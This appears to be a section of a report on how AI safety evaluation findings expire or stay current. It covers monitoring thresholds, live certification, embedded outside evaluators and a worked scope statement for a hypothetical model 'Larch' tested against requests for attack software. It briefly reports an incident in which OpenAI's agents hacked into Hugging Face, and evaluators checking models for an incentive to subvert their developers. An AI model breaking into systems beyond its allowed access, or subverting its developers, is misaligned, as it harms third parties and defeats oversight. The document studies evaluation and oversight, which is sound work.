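| Withdrawal | Mistakes in the original test | The evaluator has to learn of the mistake, and readers have to hear about the withdrawal | The evaluator discovers that its scoring missed some working attack software |

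The four work best together, with the sign-off ending at whichever comes first. The expiry date is then the latest the sign-off can end, and doesn't guarantee that the finding will hold until that day. For example, *R-BED* suggests a maximum of 90 days for an approval covering the most serious risks and a year for the least serious, but it has no data to support those figures.

An expiry date is also useful when the developer changes nothing. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence can become outdated when the data a product receives or the conditions in which people use it change. A developer's list of updates would not include either change.

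Monitoring needs its own limit, and the evaluator can calculate how well that limit would work. Suppose someone repeats the 200 filtered attacks on Larch every month and raises an alarm if more than eight succeed. If the true success rate stayed at 1.5%, fewer than one check in 200 would give a false alarm. If the rate rose to 5%, each check would have about a two in three chance of detecting the rise. A check would usually miss a rise from 1.5% to 3%.

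Withdrawal is the least developed of the four for AI. Evaluators could make it work for test reports by keeping a public page that shows whether they still stand by each result.

### Live certification and its costs

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these ways to end a sign-off in a proposal for "live certification". Each certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and means of deployment it relies on, and would define what counts as a material change. The developer would tell the auditor about changes in advance. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had reviewed it.

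Under the proposal, the frequency of checks would also depend on how fast each thing changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on the parts that change fastest, such as API behaviour and product configuration. If a new filter were added, Larch's auditor would know the same day but would not need to interview the board again.

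The most obvious objection is the money and time required. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers audits by a company's own staff, but many of the same burdens apply to outsiders. Audits of models go out of date fastest and cost the most, because they need scarce specialists and can delay releases. Quarterly audits are uncommon in any industry. They take safety staff away from their work for interviews and paperwork, and too many can cause "assurance fatigue". Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, by which time the developer may have released a successor. Most of the checking between audits would have to be automated, and human reviewers would deal with the changes it found.

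Live certification could also be too sensitive. A certificate tied to OpenAI's system fingerprint would have lapsed almost continuously during the two months that Ristea and Mavroudis studied it, even if the model's behaviour never changed. Customers would soon ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors against over-reacting, but auditors can follow that advice only if they know which changes matter.

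Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed threshold for when a change is material, such as how large a gain in capability should require a new certificate, whereas financial auditors have established ways to judge whether an error is material. A single threshold for every model and risk may never be possible, but an evaluator can set one for a particular claim using the limits and margins described above. The evaluator could specify, for example, that a certificate lapses if more than 5% of a defined set of attacks succeed. Readers could then dispute the 5% without having to guess what "material" means.

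### Outside evaluators inside the company

These methods depend on evaluators knowing what a developer has changed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Companies may use a model internally long before releasing it, so testing the final checkpoint comes too late for some risks. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't see by querying a model. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind one recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes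 that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Later readers could then check those claims against a new version.

Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice raised questions about independence. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio.

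OpenAI had a more difficult start. While it was still finalising contracts with evaluators, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

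On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It will receive samples of the run's checkpoints and monitoring records.
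- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

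Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that this access falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair, since access to selected checkpoints and records for an agreed purpose is narrower than what an employee could see.

For later versions, the greatest benefit of embedding an evaluator could be access to training records. An evaluator embedded at Larch's developer would have known what went into the three weeks of training after the March test, and could have judged whether the developer's account of it was complete. But access for four months, or to one training run, doesn't keep a finding up to date after the evaluator leaves. The developer would have to invite the evaluator back, or the agreement would have to require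 the evaluator to return after specified changes.

### A scope statement for Larch

Readers can apply these methods only if the original report contains enough detail, and few reports do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. The reports left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or how much randomness the model's settings allowed, for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no other party's result to compare it with.

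A short scope statement at the front of a sign-off would fix much of this. The evaluator of Larch could have written one in March:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter on, at most 5% of the listed attempts obtain working attack software |
| System tested | March checkpoint, identified by a hash of its weights; filter version 1; system prompt and settings attached |
| Test | 200 attempts with the filter and 200 without, March 10 to 14; prompts and scoring rules held by the evaluator |
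| Result | 3 successes with the filter and 60 without |
| Not tested | Biological weapons, theft of the weights, or any other version of Larch |
| Dependencies | Both results: weights, system prompt and settings. Filtered result only: the filter |
| Known differences from the release | The developer plans three more weeks of training |
| Comparison for later versions | The March checkpoint with filter version 1, which the developer will preserve |
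| Ends on | September 14; or a change to the weights or filter; or more than eight successes in a monthly repeat of the 200 filtered attempts; or withdrawal by the evaluator |
| Current status | A public page that the evaluator maintains |

In April the developer releases the later checkpoint. The hash no longer matches, so the claim does not cover this release. Both results depend heavily on the weights, so the evaluator should repeat all 400 attempts before anyone relies on the claim for the released model. If the tests are automated, this might take a day. If the results are the same, the evaluator issues a new statement for the April release, with the same conditions and the March version still as the comparison.

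In June the developer installs the cheaper filter. The filtered result is void and the claim lapses, but the unfiltered result stands. The evaluator needs only 200 attempts with the new filter to re-test the 5% limit. If the developer also wants to show that the new filter is at most one percentage point worse than the old one, the evaluator would need thousands of attempts, or several hundred prompts if the two filters mostly fail on the same ones.

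In September the name "larch" starts to refer to Larch 2. The statement doesn't apply to the new model, because it identifies the evaluated system by its weights. Neither earlier result counts as evidence about Larch 2, so the evaluator has to test it with and without its filter. The evaluator can reuse the 400 attempts to compare Larch 2 with the preserved March version, but should add attack methods discovered since March.
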